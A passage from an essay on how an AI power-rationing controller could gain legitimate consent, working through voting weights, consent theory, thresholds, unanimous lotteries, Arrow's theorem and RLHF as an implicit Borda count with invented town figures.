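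It seems best for every resident of the town whose power the controller can cut to have a say on the whole rule, whoever pays the bill. Outsiders should have a say on the parts that could seriously harm them. Contracts would keep a smaller role, as evidence that particular customers accepted an extra burden.

### People the count misses

Even a generous rule about who has standing leaves the problem of hearing from everyone. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest consulting a representative sample of the people an AI system will affect when it is impossible to ask them all. They add that small children may need dedicated representatives. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, but Baum thinks excluding children may matter less than their share of the population implies, because parents invest so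 much in their children's success. That is plausible for a blackout, which affects parents and children together, but less reassuring when children's interests conflict with one another. In Boston, for example, later school start times for teenagers meant earlier ones for many younger pupils.

If today's users drain a groundwater basin, people who move there in 30 years will have less water, but they can't be surveyed now. Baum sees little alternative to a proxy who tries to state the views that an absent person would hold. The town would then have to decide who appoints the proxy and how many votes it gets. A single vote would rarely change the outcome, while one vote for each future resident might outweigh everyone now alive and in effect let the proxy govern the basin. It might be more sensible to give the proxy a right to be heard and to demand reasons instead of votes, though the proxy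 would then be easier to ignore.

Baum also asks whether animals, ecosystems and AI systems should have a say. If AI systems could vote, they might outnumber the humans, because software is easy to copy. A town that lets software agents answer on behalf of residents would at least need to tie each agent's vote to one person.

People downstream of a dam can speak for themselves, but the operator may never ask them. An AI controller that holds back water to generate electricity at the evening peak can leave a fishing village short of water in the afternoon, and even a careful poll of electricity customers won't reveal this. The remedy is to trace where the water goes before deciding who gets a vote.

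Other people are left out because they have no contract with the system. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) use the term *secondary stakeholders* for people who influence AI systems without a direct contract with one. They argue that these people need sufficient information, and then a genuine chance to refuse, before they can have real agency. A household that never signed up for automated control would fit the definition if its meter readings helped train a demand forecast.

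The study is based on interviews with 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. They were recruited through channels such as researchers' chat groups and advocacy mailing lists, so they already knew a good deal about AI. Their frustrations are useful evidence about people who contribute to AI systems, but the interviews can't show what a villager below a dam would want, or whether that villager has even heard of the controller.

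### Equal votes or weighted votes

If being affected earns people a say, it seems that being affected more should earn them a larger one. Goodin argues that one person, one vote is still fair enough for a parliament, because it decides on many subjects and voters' stakes roughly balance across them. A voter with little at stake in farming, for example, may have a lot at stake in housing.

That argument fails for a body with a single job, such as a school board or a water board, which are Goodin's own examples. An AI controller that only rations power is such a body. The same households have the most to lose in every shortage, and no later decision offsets their higher stakes.

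The table shows what happens in the town if the vote of each medical household counts once, twice or three times.

| Weight of each medical household | A | B | C | Most approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 82 | 55 | B |
| 2 | 81 | 82 | 73 | B |
| 3 | 99 | 82 | 91 | A |

Tripling the medical households' weight raises their hours of electricity from one to seven. No weight would get them C, their favourite, because A always has eight more approvals than C. The east side drops from eight hours to three, while the west side gains an hour that nobody intended. Weights change how much influence a group has, but they are a clumsy way to get electricity to ventilators.

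It is also unclear where the number three would come from. One way to measure a household's stake is the gap between its best and worst plans. That gap is nine hours for medical households and seven for everyone else, which gives a weight of about 1.3, and B still wins comfortably. For A to win, someone has to judge that an hour without power is worse for a person on a ventilator than for someone whose fridge gets warm. Almost everyone would agree, but they could still disagree about whether it is twice as bad or fifty times as bad.

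Goodin warns against asking people how much they have at stake, because they would exaggerate to gain votes. A safer scheme gives everyone the same number of points each year and lets them spend more on the decisions they care about most. This works if people vote on several kinds of decision. If they vote only on power shortages, everyone will spend all their points on those, and the scheme will become equal voting again.

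An independent measure can also go wrong. In *Salyer Land Company v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District* (1973), the US Supreme Court upheld a California system in which only landowners could vote for a water district's board, with votes in proportion to the assessed value of their land. Land value is easy to check and hard to exaggerate, but using it to allocate votes excluded residents who owned no land, even though a flood could reach their homes.

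Bachmann and colleagues argue that setting the weights should itself be a democratic decision, perhaps made by a deliberative council with expert advice, so that technical arguments can't override what people want. The operator is a poor choice because, if it preferred plan A to plan B, it would only need to raise the weight from two to three, and the change would look compassionate.

But an ordinary vote has problems too. Suppose the town votes on whether to triple the medical weight, and each household votes for whichever outcome gives it more hours of power. The proposal passes by 63 to 37 because the west side gets an extra hour under plan A. The medical households win only because their interests happen to match those of the largest group. A better procedure would settle the weights before anyone knows which plans are available and use a criterion that an outsider can check, such as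 a doctor's certificate. People could then judge the principle without first calculating what it would do for them.

### When a people consents as a group

International practice already includes a form of group consent. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, calls on states to consult Indigenous peoples before taking measures that may affect them, to obtain their *free, prior and informed consent*. This means consent given without pressure, before the decision, and with knowledge of what they are being asked to accept. The conditions are similar to those for a patient's consent to surgery, but here a people gives consent through its own representative institutions, and individual members may disagree with the result.

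The declaration also addresses the boundary problem by recognizing Indigenous peoples' right to determine their own membership and choose their own representatives by their own procedures. A mining company can't pick three sympathetic villagers and report that the community has agreed. If an AI operator recruits its own panel of residents, people have the same reason to suspect that it chose those likely to agree, even if it counts their votes carefully.

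It is less certain how much Indigenous peoples can stop by refusing consent. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples is not a treaty, and governments have often read its phrase "in order to obtain" as requiring them to seek consent but not to wait for it. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), a dispute over logging and mining. The Saramaka are descendants of Africans who escaped slavery, and the court gave them protection similar to that of Indigenous peoples. It held that Suriname must obtain their consent, according to their customs and traditions, for large projects that would have a major impact within their territory.

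The practice would transfer quite well to an AI system that controls a river running through Indigenous land, because the people there usually already have an institution that can speak for them. The 18 medical households in the town, by contrast, have no council, shared procedures or authority over one another. Their common need gives them a strong claim to be heard, but they would have to organise before anyone could ask for their consent as a group. They would also have to agree on how many of the 18 must say yes before the rest are bound.

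## Must everyone agree, or is a majority enough?

The town faces the same question as its 18 medical households, which is how many people must agree before their agreement binds the others. If consent works as it does in surgery, everyone must agree, and even plan B falls 18 households short. Philosophers who wanted to base government on consent met this difficulty centuries ago. They looked for ways that people who had never said yes might still have consented, and they argued that a majority could decide for everyone.

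### Consent without a yes

*Actual consent* is an act, such as signing a form or ticking a box. Few residents of any town have done anything like that for the rules of their grid. In *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke (1689) held that people are naturally free and that only their own consent can subject them to a government. Since few people had expressly consented to theirs, he also counted *tacit consent*, which people give without putting it into words. In his view, anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or travels on its highway consents to its laws for as long as they do so. By that reasoning, a tenant on the east side consents to the AI controller each time she turns on a lamp.

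Locke adds that someone becomes a member of a country's society only by an express promise, not by living quietly under its laws. Tacit consent would therefore oblige the tenant to put up with the controller's cuts without giving her any claim to help write its rules.

The philosopher David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and has no savings is not free to leave his country. He said the peasant consents no more than a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying, when leaving would mean drowning. The tenant is in much the same position, because only one set of wires serves her building and she can't afford batteries.

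Hume also argues that staying can express consent only if people think the matter depends on their choice, and most people think of a government as something settled before they arrived. This point matters at least as much for a grid. Hume's best example of tacit consent is a foreigner who learns a country's laws and then settles there. A family that read the rationing rules before buying a house in the town would come close, but there can't be many such families.

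Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, keeps tacit consent but makes it much harder to give. A chairman proposes moving a board meeting to Tuesday, asks for objections and hears none. The members have consented by saying nothing, because their silence meets five conditions:

- They know that someone is asking for their consent.
- They have a reasonable time in which to object, and they know how.
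- They know when that time ends.
- Objecting is reasonably easy.
- Objecting will not have extremely harmful consequences for them.

If the chairman had asked objectors to cut off an arm, silence would have shown nothing.

A utility could meet the first four conditions with a clear letter, a prepaid reply card and a deadline. Whether it meets the fifth depends on what it does when a tenant uses the card to object. Disconnecting her would violate the condition. If the company files her card and switches the controller on anyway, she isn't penalized for objecting, but her objection has no effect, and it is hard to see what permission she would have given by staying silent. The remaining option is to let a single objection stop the scheme, which is a rule of unanimity.

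Simmons also separates consent from other reasons for going along with a scheme. People who enjoy roads and police protection may owe something in return out of fairness or gratitude, whether or not they ever consented. Fairness is probably the best reason for the tenant to put up with a power cut, since her neighbours' power is cut too. But that argument holds only to the extent that the rationing plan is fair, and treating her use of a lamp as consent doesn't strengthen it.

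Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, still defends a looser view that drops residence and defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. An operator could at least observe that by counting complaints. But Xcel's customers in Colorado went six years without a revolt against a lockout clause that some of them had never noticed, so an operator can learn very little from that kind of silence.

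*Hypothetical consent* is what people would agree to under suitable conditions. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing their society's principles without knowing their own place in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls held that political authority is legitimate exactly when it follows principles its subjects agree to. T. M. Scanlon, another philosopher in this *contractualist* tradition, asked which principles nobody could reasonably reject.

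Simmons objects that if someone would have consented, we learn something about their frame of mind, but they have not given permission. Contractualists can accept this and still use imagined agreement to test whether a rule is justifiable to each person, including a person who cannot leave. This suits the tenant's case fairly well, because she needs a rule she has no good reason to complain about more than she needs to give formal consent.

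If a household did not know which group it belonged to, its choice would depend on how cautious it was. A household that wanted the most hours on average would choose B, the plan with the highest total. A more cautious household would choose C, which gives everyone at least five hours. An AI system could run thousands of these imagined choices with simulated residents, like the simulated players in the investment game. This could predict whether a household would agree, but the household would still not have given its permission.

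### Why a majority might bind everyone

Locke requires everyone's consent only once, at the founding of a community. After that the majority decides, for two reasons. A body can move only one way at a time, so it must go where "the greater force carries it". And unanimity is "next to impossible ever to be had", because illness and business keep people away and those who attend disagree. The founders can expressly agree to require a number larger than a majority.

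The first argument shows that a group needs some rule for deciding, but not that the rule should be a simple majority. The second is a good practical point.

Simmons points out that majority consent fits badly with the rest of the theory. If only my own consent can bind me, then my neighbours' consent cannot, however many neighbours I have. On a more generous reading, the founders promised one another to accept majority decisions, so an outvoted founder is bound by that promise. This doesn't explain why the majority can bind people who arrived later, which includes nearly everyone on a power grid. A majority's right to decide for the tenant therefore needs a justification other than her consent.

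### What a threshold costs

In "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions", a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock consider how a self-interested person would choose among voting rules, given two kinds of cost. *External costs* are the harm that a person expects from decisions other people make against their wishes. These costs fall as the required share of votes rises, and they reach zero at unanimity, when the person can refuse anything harmful. *Decision costs* are the time and effort of reaching agreement, which grow as more people have to agree. The best threshold is the share of votes at which the sum of the two costs is lowest.

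The table applies this to one household in the town, using invented figures in dollars per year. The last column shows the total if software cut the cost of reaching agreement by three-quarters.

| Households that must agree | External costs | Decision costs | Total | Total with cheaper agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 300 | 20 | 320 | 305 |
| 67 | 200 | 40 | 240 | 210 |
| 80 | 100 | 80 | 180 | 120 |
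| 90 | 40 | 200 | 240 | 90 |
| 100 | 0 | 600 | 600 | 150 |

The best threshold in this calculation is 80, and it rises to 90 when agreement becomes easier to reach. Nothing in the calculation favours 51. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that a rational person would always support unanimous consent if reaching agreement took almost no time or effort. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they treat these decision costs as the only rational economic reason to accept less. Software agents that bargain on people's behalf would therefore strengthen the case for high thresholds by lowering decision costs, at least if the agents could be trusted.

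The calculation works best when people cannot guess which side of future votes they will be on, because they will all fill in the table in roughly the same way. The medical households can guess, and they expect more harm from other people's decisions, so they would choose a higher threshold than their neighbours. The town would then need another rule to decide which threshold to use.

People lose when a group does something they oppose, but also when it fails to do something they want. In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae counted both kinds of loss, and Michael Taylor proved the resulting theorem in general form. Suppose each person is equally likely to support or oppose a proposal, independently of everyone else, and minds getting an unwanted decision exactly as much as failing to get a wanted one. Then simple majority rule gives each person the lowest chance of being on the losing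 side.

If people are interchangeable, each person's chance of losing equals the average share of people who lose. Majority rule keeps that share lowest because the losing side is always the smaller one. In a group of five, a person loses 31 per cent of the time if three votes are enough, 37.5 per cent if four are needed, and 47 per cent under unanimity.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Suppose an unwanted measure hurts three times as much as a missed one. Adopting a proposal harms each opponent by three units, while rejecting it harms each supporter by one, so adopting it does less total harm only when more than 75 per cent are in favour. If an unwanted measure hurts nine times as much, the threshold is 90 per cent. Emergency power cuts can injure people, so I expect few residents would weigh an unwanted cut and a missed one equally.

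The assumption of independence also fails, because all 18 medical households want the same thing in every shortage. The theorem, like Goodin's case for equal votes, applies better to a council that decides on many subjects than to a body that only rations electricity.

### Holdouts and the default

Requiring unanimity can also go wrong, because a single household can keep everyone on a worse plan. Suppose plan D is already in force and gives west households three hours of power, east households two and medical households five. Every household would get more under either A or C. But a west household can refuse C in the hope of getting A, an east household can refuse A in the hope of getting C, and everyone stays on D while they wait.

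A household that prefers C to D can also withhold its signature until the neighbours pay for it. Economists call this the *holdout problem*. The last person to sign has the strongest position, because the other signatures have no effect without theirs, so each household has a reason to sign last. This is one reason to expect the difficulty of reaching agreement to rise so steeply near 100.

A unanimity rule also favours the existing arrangement. If the town starts with B, moving to A would hurt the east side and moving to C would hurt both sides, so B stays and the medical households keep their single hour. If it starts with A, the west side blocks every change. If it starts with C, the east side blocks A and the medical households block B. Any of the three plans stays in place if it is the default, and the operator usually sets the default.

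The standard reply is that those who gain from a change can compensate those who lose. Moving from B to C would give the medical households 162 more household-hours but take 209 from everyone else, so the medical households could not fully compensate their neighbours in electricity. They would have to offer money, which means a family with a ventilator would be paying to get out of an arrangement it never chose.

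On a grid, refusing every plan is not a way of leaving things alone either. The shortage arrives anyway, and the operator falls back on its emergency procedure or loses control of the system. A rule that requires everyone's agreement to act is therefore also a rule that lets one household impose the fallback on the other 99. (A veto for particular groups over particular plans is more limited, and raises different problems.)

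### Mixing plans until everyone accepts

Suppose every household in the town demands an average of at least six hours of power per shortage. No single plan satisfies everyone, because A gives the east side three hours, B gives the medical households one and C gives the west side five. But the controller could choose at random in each shortage, with a 40 per cent chance of B and a 60 per cent chance of C. West households would then average 6.2 hours, east households 6.8 and medical households 6.4, so all 100 households would accept.

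*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies how to find such a mixture, which it calls a lottery. Each option has a value between 0 and 1 to each person, who accepts a lottery if its average value, weighted by how often each option comes up, reaches their threshold. In practice, the threshold might be the value the person gets from the current system. Nobody has to reveal any of these numbers, because the method asks only yes-or-no questions such as "would you accept this lottery?"

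In the town, the method might start with a proposal to use A for every shortage, put to households one at a time. The 45 west households accept, but the first east household refuses. The next step is to work out everything that household would accept. It is asked about each plan alone, then about mixtures of a plan it rejects and one it accepts. Each question about a mixture halves the remaining range, until it is clear where the household's answer changes from no to yes. Between A and B, for example, this household starts to accept at 60 per cent B. With five plans, four such points are enough.

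The next proposal is A in 40 per cent of shortages and B in 60 per cent. The west and east households all accept it, but the first medical household refuses because it would average only 3.4 hours. Once the method includes that household's limits as well, its next proposal is A in 8 of every 33 shortages, B in 12 and C in 13. West households average 7.1 hours and every other household averages exactly six, so all 100 accept.

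If hours and minimums are whole numbers, this would take 300 questions, 74 of them to the two households that refused. Working out every household's limits would take 3,700. If somebody had suggested the 40–60 mixture of B and C at the start, 100 questions would have been enough.

The method searches for an acceptable mixture, not the fairest one. The west side gets the extra hour because the method uses as much as it can of whichever plan is listed first. If C came first, the medical households would average 8.1 hours and the other two groups exactly six. So someone could quietly favour a group by choosing the order of the plans, even though every household had agreed to the result.

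If every household demands seven hours, no mixture works. Two west households, two east households and one medical household together need 35 hours, but A gives them 31, B gives them 33, C gives them 32, and D and E give them far less, so no mixture can reach 35. The most the town can guarantee every household is about 6.45 hours.

Choo and colleagues show that when no agreement exists, a small group is always enough to prove it. The group never needs more people than there are options, and in the town one household of each type is enough. This is probably the most useful part of their work for a real utility, because people who know that agreement is impossible can stop bargaining and change the options. The town might, for example, lend batteries to the medical households and ask again.

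The number of questions grows with the number of people n, the number of options m and how finely people judge the options (a smaller ε is finer). In the worst case, the method above needs on the order of n² + nm log(1/ε) questions. A second method is to learn the limits of a random sample of people, propose a mixture to everyone, and make those who refuse it more likely to be in the next sample. On average, this needs on the order of nm log n + min(n, m³ log n) × m log(1/ε) questions.

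The m³ log n in that formula limits how many people have to answer the long series of questions. With five plans and a million households, that is fewer than 2,000 households, ignoring constant factors. The others would still have to answer a few questions each. Choo and colleagues prove that any method that is always correct needs a total number of questions that grows at least in proportion to n, which makes sense, since nobody can confirm that everyone agrees without asking them.

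Finding the mixture that the most households accept is computationally harder than finding one that every household accepts. Choo and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even when every person's limits are already recorded, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case.

Their analysis also sets aside the possibility that people answer strategically, which brings the holdout problem back. A west household that would accept six hours could raise its share by insisting on seven, and there would still be an agreement. If it insisted on seven and a half, no acceptable mixture would exist, and all 100 households would be back with the default. This incentive to bluff makes honest answers especially hard to count on.

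### What an average hides

The 40–60 mixture gives the medical households 6.4 hours on average, but they get ten hours in some shortages and only one in the rest. When they get one hour, a ventilator with a four-hour battery can run out, and ten hours in a later shortage won't help the patient who couldn't breathe.

The mathematics allows people to judge a plan by something other than its average hours. A medical household could give a value of 1 to any plan with at least six hours and 0 to any other, and set its threshold close to 1. B could then hardly ever appear in the mixture. Without B, the east side can average six hours only if the controller always uses C, which leaves the west side with five, so the unanimous agreement disappears. It existed only because the example assumed that people on medical equipment would accept a dangerous day in exchange for a comfortable one.

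It matters that the method asks people about the mixture itself, because a family can refuse it for reasons that don't appear in any meter reading. An operator that instead calculated everyone's average hours from its own data could announce unanimous acceptance without learning that the family had refused.

A mixture also fits badly with Dong and colleagues' idea of permission, which requires every permitted option to be defensible on its own. All 100 households might accept the lottery, but 18 of them would reject B alone, and they may get B on the day of a shortage. It would be safer to set a minimum for every shortage first, then look for agreement on averages only among the plans that meet it. With the present menu, a six-hour minimum for medical equipment leaves only A and C, and no mixture of those two satisfies everyone.

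### ARIA's search for shared risk limits

Choo and colleagues had support from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds research. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that use a mathematical model of, say, a power grid to check whether other AI systems' actions meet a safety specification. The programme's intended applications included energy and transport. In October 2024, ARIA offered £3.4 million, in the call for proposals for *Safeguarded AI* (2024), for research on how to decide collectively what such a specification permits.

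The call included questions about how representative groups could deliberate about acceptable risk, and which bargaining methods could handle differences in goals and risk tolerance that discussion would not remove. It also included a request for ways to draw up *societal risk curves*, which plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. Engineers already use these for nuclear power and aviation. A similar curve for power cuts would be a good answer to the problem with averages, because residents could accept frequent brief cuts and still strictly limit long ones.

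Six teams joined ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* under this strand. One, led by Markus Brill at the University of Warwick, works on combining people's safety preferences using social choice theory.

The wider programme has since changed direction. According to ARIA's current description of *Safeguarded AI*, frontier AI advanced faster than the agency had projected, and its assumption that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available proved wrong. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems, though first-round projects can run to completion. Its revised thesis of May 2026 focuses on mathematical tools for checking AI-made software and on cybersecurity, where it is now spending £22 million on eight projects.

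ARIA still lists energy grid balancing among the areas where it could demonstrate its tools, but the cancelled round was the programme's most obvious way to test collectively chosen risk limits on a working grid. Choo and colleagues proved theorems rather than running a trial with real households.

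## How can conflicting preferences be combined into one policy?

Even if the town agrees on how many households must accept a plan, more than one plan may pass. Which one the town adopts can then depend on the aggregation rule it uses to choose among them. The table applies seven common rules to the same 100 households.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 45 | 37 | 18 | A |
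| Borda points | 308 | 283 | 273 | A |
| Approvals | 63 | 82 | 55 | B |
| Total hours | 642 | 674 | 627 | B |
| Hours of the worst-off group | 3 | 1 | 5 | C |
| Nash product, as average hours | 5.7 | 5.5 | 6.1 | C |
| One-against-one majorities | beats B 63–37 | beats C 82–18 | beats A 55–45 | none |

The *Borda count* gives a plan four points for each household that ranks it first, three for each that ranks it second, and so on down to zero. The *Nash product* multiplies together the hours of all 100 households. The table shows its hundredth root, a kind of average that falls sharply when any household gets very little.

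Because of the cycle in the last row, whoever picks a controller's rival could choose the outcome, and so could whoever sets the order of the votes. If the town first votes between A and B and then puts the winner against C, C wins. Starting with a different pair leads to A or B instead.

The three rules based on hours avoid cycles, but each contains a judgement about people. Adding up hours assumes that an hour is worth the same to everyone. If an hour is worth 1.3 times as much to a household with medical equipment, C overtakes B by 681 to 679. The worst-off rule ranks plans only by the minimum hours any household gets, so it would rank C above a plan that left one household a minute short of five hours and gave everyone else ten.

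The Nash product has the advantage that doubling one household's numbers doesn't change the ranking of plans, because it doubles the product for every plan. But the ranking does depend on where counting starts. The table counts only the ten hours of the shortage. If the controller also counts the other 14 hours of the day, when everyone has power, B has the largest product.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which studies how to train one AI model for several parties, treats these three rules as members of a single family. The family's formula adds up each household's hours raised to the power 1 − ρ, where a larger ρ means more concern for people who get little. At ρ = 0 the rule is total hours, around ρ = 1 it becomes the Nash product, and as ρ grows without limit it becomes the worst-off rule. In the town, the winner changes from B to C when ρ rises above about 0.58. An engineer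 could set ρ without realising that it determines whether a ventilator runs for one hour or ten.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

It is natural to hope for a better rule that avoids all these difficulties. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, for rules based only on rankings, there is none that meets five modest-looking conditions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets them out, they are:

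- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering.** It always produces a complete ranking of the options, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Non-dictatorship.** No single person's strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.
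- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

The theorem states that when there are more than two options, no rule satisfies all five.

Pairwise majority voting fails the ordering condition, as the town's cycle shows. The Borda count fails independence. Suppose the medical households decide that B is slightly better than D and E, and move it from last place to third. Nobody has changed whether they prefer A or B, but B's score rises to 319 and B overtakes A.

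The theorem undermines the idea that a group has one true preference which a clever enough system could discover. A controller that claims to carry out "what the town wants" should therefore explain to the town the rule it uses to combine preferences. The political scientist William Riker took the theorem as proof that government by the will of the people is impossible, but that conclusion is too strong, because the theorem doesn't show that every rule is equally bad or that groups can't decide.

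With only two options, majority voting satisfies all of the theorem's conditions. With more options, it still avoids cycles if people's preferences follow a common pattern. For example, if the town were choosing only how long each rotating power cut should last, most households would probably have a favourite length and like other lengths less the further they were from it. Such preferences are called *single-peaked*. If all voters have them and the number of voters is odd, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option in a majority vote.

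Arrow accepted that a rule need not handle preferences that will never arise. If selfish people are dividing a pie, for example, nobody will ask for a smaller piece. But ruling out unselfish preferences does not stop the majorities from cycling in the town, where every household already cares only about its own hours. Each of A, B and C is the worst of the three for some group.

It is also unclear how often cycles would occur in real towns. If every combination of rankings were equally likely, cycles would be common in large electorates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. A shortage that sets three neighbourhoods against one another may be unusually likely to produce a cycle.

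The last way out is to use more than rankings. Comparing total hours always gives a consistent ranking, because hours measure the size of gains and losses, which rankings leave out. Arrow thought it meaningless to add one person's satisfaction to another's. Amartya Sen, another economist, replied that someone judging what is best for a society may need such comparisons. Sen's position seems better for a power cut, although the town would disagree about the numbers, as it did over weighted votes.

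### Rules that reward lying

A rule can also fail because people have a reason to answer dishonestly. Under the Borda count, the town gets plan A, which leaves the east side with three hours. If just 13 of the 37 east households falsely rank A last, A drops to 282 points, B wins with 283, and the whole east side gets eight hours.

The west side might then retaliate. If all 37 east households have moved A to the bottom and the 45 west households respond by ranking B and C below D and E, plan D wins with 245 points, even though nobody approves of it and it would give the west side three hours. Borda reportedly answered complaints of this kind by saying that his scheme was intended only for honest men.

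Changing the voting method won't fully solve the problem. In the early 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that pick a single winner. The computer scientist Shah states it in lecture slides using three properties. A rule is *strategyproof* if no voter can get a better result by misreporting a preference. It is *onto* if every option can win under some set of votes, and *nondictatorial* if no voter's favourite always wins. With three or more options, no deterministic rule has all three properties.

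Lying may not always help, and people may not know when it does. To know, an east household would need a good idea of how everyone else was voting. Software agents that answer for households might be better at working this out, which is a drawback of using them.

The word "deterministic" matters too, because the town could instead draw one household at random and adopt its favourite plan. No household would gain by lying, since its answer counts only when it is drawn, and no household would be fixed in advance as the dictator. Koster and colleagues used a similar method in their investment game for this reason. In the town, the draw would select A in 45 per cent of shortages, B in 37 per cent and C in 18 per cent. However, it would leave the medical households with a single hour in more than a third of shortages.

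If a controller only adds up hours, people don't report anything to it, so they can't gain by lying. Once they have to report how much an hour is worth to them, they again have an incentive to exaggerate. A broader theorem by Gibbard shows that collecting scores instead of rankings doesn't remove this incentive.

### When nobody chooses a rule

An AI developer can build an aggregation rule into a system without ever discussing how to combine people's preferences. Bachmann and colleagues observe that when stakeholders disagree during AI development, the combining of their preferences "usually takes place implicitly (or not at all)". The best-studied example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a standard way of training chatbots. People compare two responses and say which is better. A *reward model* learns to give each response a score that predicts those choices, and the chatbot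 is trained to produce responses with high scores. A utility could train a grid controller the same way by showing residents pairs of rationing plans.

The usual reward model assumes that the chance that a person prefers option y to option z is σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is an option's score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the same S-shaped curve used to predict votes in the investment game. Training fits the scores to make the observed choices as likely as possible. This treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion, so a group in which 63 people prefer A and 37 prefer B looks the same as 100 people who are each 63 per cent sure they prefer A.

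In fact the procedure amounts to a voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, give a proof for an idealised case. It assumes that the trainer knows the true share of people who prefer each option in every pair, and that the model can give each option any score it likes, independently of the others. It also assumes that the best-fitting scores are finite. At those scores, a tiny change in r(y) can't improve the fit, which gives the following condition for every option y:

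average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of the share preferring y to z

The right-hand side is y's Borda score, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers y to a randomly chosen rival. The left-hand side increases with r(y). An option with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher learned reward, so the model ranks the options exactly as the Borda count does.

In the town, A is preferred in 77 per cent of comparisons with a random rival, B in 71 per cent and C in 68 per cent. The reward model would rank A first, and a controller strongly optimised for those scores would almost always choose it. This amounts to using the Borda count, though no resident would have voted to adopt that rule and the engineers might not know they had used it.

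Some developers first replace each split with the majority's answer, so 63–37 becomes "A is better". As Halpern and colleagues explain, this changes the rule to counting how many head-to-head contests each option wins. In the town, A, B and C each win three contests, so they tie.

Borda-style scoring tends to reward compromise, which many people would call a virtue. A wins because no group ranks it below third, whereas the medical households rank B last. But Borda can also favour a bland option over one that a large group strongly wants, and a third choice may not be tolerable for a group like the east side, whose third choice gives it three hours of power.

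A more troubling weakness is that the result depends on which other options are compared. It could change if a planning program generated a near-copy of B or C that gave every household one minute less power.

| Options compared | A | B | C | Highest Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to E | 308 | 283 | 273 | A |
| D and E removed | 108 | 119 | 73 | B |
| Near-copy of B added | 371 | 383 | 291 | B |
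| Near-copy of C added | 353 | 365 | 373 | C |

Nobody's preferences change between the rows. The near-copies give the controller no new information about what people want, but they still change the plan. Scheduling software could produce many versions of the same plan as easily as a language model produces many versions of the same answer. Someone who wanted C could win by adding a duplicate that nobody would ever choose.

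Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to options that have many similar alternatives. It works if the designer can measure how similar two options are. For rationing plans, somebody would have to decide whether moving an hour of power from a west household to a ventilator counts as a small change.

Real reward models also calculate scores from features of the options, so they can't score each option independently, and their rankings can go against even a unanimous preference. The survey describes a theorem showing that, for simple models that add up weighted features, the best-fitting model sometimes ranks two responses in the opposite order from the one everyone prefers, because other comparisons have more influence on the same weights. A controller that scores plans by cost and total hours could make that mistake if a feature people cared about was missing or poorly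 represented.

Comparisons also reveal little about how strongly people feel. If choosing A over B gains a west household one hour and a medical household six, and both always pick the plan with more hours, the reward model can't tell them apart. In another example, from the survey, one response is worth 2 to everybody and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but the Nash product is higher for the first. A single comparison from each person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one that is evenly and bitterly divided.

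Researchers measure how much welfare a choice can lose by its *distortion*, the highest possible total welfare divided by the total welfare of the chosen option. They calculate this ratio for the worst case that fits the comparisons. Suppose everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and η measures how reliably people choose the option they prefer. For large η, the worst-case distortion of the Borda winner grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². Higher reliability makes the bound worse because when people always choose the option they prefer, their choices don't show how much they prefer it.

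Under the survey's assumptions, a different rule, the *maximal lottery*, has a worst-case distortion of about η/2, which is as low as any rule can get with one comparison per person. It picks a mixture of options that no other option or mixture beats on average in majority contests. In the town, the mixture is A in 64 per cent of shortages, B in 10 per cent and C in 26 per cent. The rule gives each plan in the cycle a share of shortages instead of choosing one arbitrarily, and adding an exact duplicate of one plan wouldn't change the chances of the others. But the medical households would still be left with one hour in one shortage out of ten.

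Asking people better questions may help more than improving the formula that combines their answers. Under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how strongly different kinds of people feel, and the time people take to answer can also be informative. For an electric utility, asking which households have a ventilator would be even more useful.

### Comparing whole policies

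The town has so far chosen one plan for one shortage. A real controller faces heatwaves, repairs and half-empty batteries, and what it does today affects what it can do tomorrow. It needs a *policy*, a rule for what to do in every situation. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) examines how to combine the preferences of people who want different policies.

The obvious method is to write down a reward function for each person, add them up and find the policy with the highest total. But a reward function learned from someone's behaviour has no natural scale. Doubling every number in it would leave that person's best policy the same, so no one could ever detect the doubling by watching them. It could still change the total a great deal, because that person's preferences would have twice the weight.

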